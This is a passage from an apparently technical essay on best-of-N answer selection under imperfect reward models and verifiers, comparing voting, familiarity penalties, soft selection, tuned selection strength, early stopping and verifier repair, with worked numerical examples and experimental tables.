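CRISP used about as many tokens as best-of-N on MATH, but took about 55% longer. It also needs final answers it can compare. Programs have no such answers, but a system could group them by their outputs on the same inputs. In the positive-numbers task, a list with decimals would separate the three correct programs from the one with the integer bug.

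Combining answers by majority vote can work well with variety. When Lee and colleagues went from one plan to four in pools of 16 candidates, majority voting gained more than best-of-N with all three language models, and also when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans. In Li and colleagues' temperature experiment, voting held steady while best-of-N declined. Voting benefits when different approaches agree mainly on correct answers. But on the hardest problems, where variety is most needed, correct answers are usually too rare for voting to select them often.

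### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar candidates

A second approach is to penalize candidates that look unlike those the verifier was trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts an idea from reinforcement learning, where a "curious" system seeks out situations that it predicts badly. The paper's method, caution, avoids those situations instead.

The method trains a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. It needs no labels, only prompts and the language model's own answers to them. The predictor does well on answers like those in its training data and badly on others, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. The system then selects the candidate with the highest value of

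proxy score − λ × (prediction error)²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty costs about as much as scoring the answer.

Yu and colleagues tested this with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K problems. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the highest accuracy at any N, and the second is accuracy at N = 512.

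| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline. Of the penalty weights tested, on a scale from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone), 0.6 and 0.8 gave the best results at N = 512. The predictor had to learn from the reward model's activations. When it instead learned to reproduce a network with random weights, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%.

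On the two harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical-looking answer. This is good evidence that the reward model was misleading there, but it also raises concern about what the penalty rewards. Some of the penalty's benefit comes from answer format. Yu and colleagues note that many answers to easier problems have the right result in the wrong form, and that the penalty filters these out. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer without the required final line first out of 1,000, and applying the penalty moved it to 996th.

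None of these experiments varied the diversity of the pool, so they don't show directly whether caution cancels the benefit of variety. It could, because the predictor learns from the language model's usual answers and may penalize a correct solution that uses an unusual method as much as an unusual mistake. The supporting theorem doesn't cover this case. It proves that caution beats best-of-N by a margin that grows with N, but in a simplified setting where true quality depends only on familiar features of an answer. Unfamiliar features can therefore mislead the reward model but can't improve the answer.

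Retraining the predictor on answers from the wider pool would stop it from penalising the new methods, but also the new mistakes, because both would become familiar. The predictor should penalise answers that the reward model hasn't learned to judge, and the language model's usual answers are only a rough guide to which those are. Yu and colleagues suggest that training the predictor on the prompts used to train the reward model would be better.

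A system can give less weight to the score of an unfamiliar candidate without assuming that the candidate is worse. In the bell-curve model, the best estimate of quality is the score, measured from the pool's average, times var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)). Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 among both familiar and unfamiliar candidates, while the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar ones and 1.5 for unfamiliar ones. A familiar candidate with a score of 1.5 then has an expected quality of 1.2, and an unfamiliar one with a score of 3 has an expected quality of 0.92. With a score of 4, the unfamiliar candidate would have an expected quality of 1.23 and would win. The correction therefore still allows an exceptional unfamiliar candidate to be chosen, but it requires an estimate of how large the errors on unfamiliar candidates are.

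### Selecting less sharply

Soft best-of-N picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. A candidate with score r gets a probability proportional to exp(βr), where β controls how much a higher score raises the probability. With β = 5 and scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the probabilities are 56%, 34%, 8% and 2%. At β = 0 all candidates are equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

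*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) explains when softer selection should help. Its bound on the shortfall from the best possible answer has three parts. One shrinks as N grows, and another grows with the verifier's error. The third, ln(C)/β, is the loss from soft selection, where C is 1 divided by the chance that a single draft is the best possible answer. The measure of error also depends on β. It is the average squared error when selection is very soft, and the largest error on any answer under best-of-N. If variety adds a rare kind of answer that the verifier misjudges badly, the largest error may rise a lot and the average hardly at all, so softness should help most in such cases. If the verifier makes no errors, the bound favours ordinary best-of-N.

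In their experiment, Olmo-2 1B answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, and a judge model rated the harmlessness of the selected responses from 0 to 1. With a weak reward model, best-of-N got worse at large N, and softer selection reduced the decline. But using a stronger reward model made far more difference than softening the selection. Ratings were all between about 0.48 and 0.52 with the weak model and rose above 0.8 with the stronger one.

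The gains were also modest in Khattar and colleagues' study, where robots chose among 75 candidate actions. The table gives the best value of β for each verifier fault. Without selection, the safe completion rate was 43.8% and the violation rate was 10.3%.

| Fault in the verifier | Safe completion, best-of-75 → soft | Violations, best-of-75 → soft |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm too weak (β = 16) | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
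| Simulated arm too strong (β = 8) | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Random errors in position (β = 2) | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

With 600 episodes per setting, a 4-point difference in safe completion is only about 1.5 times its standard error. Khattar and colleagues also tried several values of β on the same tasks, which makes the best one look better than it is. No value was best for every fault.

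They also adjusted how much weight the verifier gave to safety and to progress. In the hardest tasks near people, with soft selection and the arm that responded too strongly, this raised the number of safe completions from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across all 57 tasks not used for fitting, however, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With the arm that responded too weakly, both safe completion and violations got worse.

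### Finding the right amount of selection

Khalaf and colleagues offer a way to choose β or N. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true quality, ranks them by proxy score and calculates how average quality would change with the strength of selection. For soft best-of-N, it looks for the point where

covariance(true quality, proxy rank) = 0

among the answers that the system would submit. Below that point, the higher-ranked submissions are still better on average, so sharper selection helps. Beyond it, they are worse. In the experiment where the reward model misranked only the top-scoring answers, the tuned method improved true quality by 10% over best-of-N from about 50 candidates on, even when the fault affected only the top 5% of answers.

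Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. Its trade-off between proxy score and KL divergence is almost optimal, with an excess divergence of less than 0.01 nats. A developer has to tune only the average number of candidates. Because the method still picks the highest-scoring candidate each time, it limits exploitation only if that average is low enough.

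A setting tuned on one pool may be wrong for another. In the earlier invented example based on Gao and colleagues' law, the best N is about 1,400 for the narrow pool but 37 for the wider one. A developer who tuned N on the narrow pool and then introduced more varied prompts would gain 0.75 from selection, compared with 1.06 at the right N. HedgeTune would find the new setting, but only if true quality were measured on a fresh sample from the wider pool. If quality changes direction more than once, the algorithm could also return the wrong turning point.

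Yano and colleagues estimate the risk of exploitation from the scores alone, without measuring true quality. Their method, tail-tension early stopping, draws at least 32 candidates for a problem and fits two bell curves to their scores. It treats the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones. If the wrong answers' scores are more spread out, it estimates n*, the number of candidates at which the highest score among the wrong answers matches the highest among the correct ones, and stops after drawing that many. With RAMO, a reward model for which accuracy often fell as more candidates were drawn, early stopping was more accurate than best-of-N on the problems with reward hacking and used far fewer candidates. On problems where accuracy kept rising, early stopping did not help.

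More variety could make this method less reliable, because the two curves may not correspond to correct and wrong answers. In a pool from a weak and a strong model, they may correspond to the two models instead. The stopping point, n*, can also come too late. In the earlier example, accuracy peaked near 30 candidates, but n* was about 3,000.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adapts the selection rule to the scores. As Yano and colleagues describe it, the method selects more aggressively when the scores have light tails and more cautiously when they have heavy ones. They point out that a heavy tail is harmless if it consists of correct answers. This matters for varied pools, where a few excellent answers can produce the same heavy tail as a few overrated ones.

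### Repairing the verifier where it will be used

If a wider pool contains mistakes the verifier has not learned to recognise, the most direct remedy is to label some of them. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, taking half the labels from the robot's own searches recovered more than 80% of the loss from hard search, without increasing the total number of labels. The robot still did slightly better without any search.

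Bakshi and Bose also propose a search rule that a developer calibrates on 100 ranked pairs of the robot's own proposals. A sample of that size can reveal a serious failure. Across the robot's plans, the drawer verifier's scores had a correlation of 0.07 with true return. If scores and returns were both bell-shaped, the verifier would rank only about 52% of pairs of those plans correctly, compared with 88% of held-out pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so a developer could tell 52% from 88% but could easily miss a difference between 52% and 60%. Random pairs also provide little information about the upper tail, since 200 proposals contain only about two from the top 1%. Checking the highest-scoring candidates as well would help a developer find blind spots.

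Adding one test can be enough to repair a set of unit tests. In the positive-numbers task, a test with decimals would catch the integer bug. The table shows how often the system would then submit a correct program from each of the three invented pools.

| | Narrow pool | Wider pool A | Wider pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 55% | 83% | 42% |
| With a decimal test | 57% | 94% | 57% |

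The new test helps the wider pools most, because they contained the bug more often. If the test is right, it rejects no correct programs. But someone has to find the bug first, and the next change of prompts may introduce another.

### Combining several verifiers

Different verifiers may also catch different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025) introduces Weaver, a method that combines many weak reward models and judge models into one score and gives more weight to those that appear more accurate. This weighting can reduce the influence of a bad verifier, but it can't remove a mistake that all the verifiers share.

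Repeated judging can even lower the precision ceiling. The ceiling depends on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, so it falls whenever repeated judging raises the false positive rate by a larger proportion than the true positive rate. With a majority vote, this can happen when most judges accept a typical wrong answer. Suppose nine judges vote independently on each answer, and each judge accepts 90% of correct answers.

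| Chance that one judge accepts a wrong answer | Chance that the majority accepts it | Ratio of true to false positive rate, one judge → majority |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 2.25 → 3.75 |
| 60% | 73% | 1.50 → 1.36 |

Iyengar's results on MATH-500 fit the second row, since a majority vote of nine judges lowered the ratio from 1.84 to 1.79. If new prompts lead to more mistakes that most judges miss, a panel that helped with the old pool could lower precision with the new one.

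### Which methods act on the harm from variety?

Soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson and early stopping use only the scores, so they treat pools that vary in quality and pools that vary in verifier error the same way if the scores are the same. In the bell-curve model, a fixed share of any lead in score reflects better quality, so softer selection shrinks the user's gain and the verifier's overestimate by the same proportion. These methods weaken selection overall, and help only where the highest scores are especially unreliable.

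The earlier example with two approaches shows how much the choice of method can matter. Approach A gives a correct solution 80% of the time and approach B 20% of the time. Another 20% of approach B's solutions contain a mistake that the verifier overrates. Suppose that correct solutions score 1, overrated ones 1.5 and all others 0, and that all overrated solutions have the same final answer. The table gives the chance of submitting a correct solution.

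| Method | One approach, chosen at random | Half from each approach |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 64% | 63% |
| Stop at two candidates | 62% | 68% |
| Soft best-of-4, β = 3 | 65% | 69% |
| Add up scores by final answer | 67% | 86% |
| Always prefer the more familiar approach | 64% | 62% |
| Repair the blind spot | 79% | 97% |

With best-of-4, variety brings no benefit. Stopping sooner or selecting softly recovers a little of the benefit of variety, even though β = 3 is close to the best setting for the mixed pool. Summing scores recovers much more, because correct solutions from the two approaches contribute to the same total.

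The familiarity row assumes that either approach is equally likely to be the familiar one, and that the penalty on unfamiliar answers is strong enough to override the scores. The system then ignores half of the mixed pool, so it gets no benefit from variety. If the penalty applied only to the overrated mistake, the method would do as well as repairing the blind spot. The penalty can therefore preserve the benefit of variety only if unfamiliar mistakes look different from unfamiliar correct answers.

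Adding up scores is less effective when correct answers are rare. If both approaches were correct half as often, best-of-4 would submit a correct solution from the mixed pool 46% of the time. Adding up scores would raise this to 53%, and repairing the blind spot would raise it to 71%. Adding up scores would then recover less than a third of the accuracy lost to the blind spot, compared with about two thirds in the original example.
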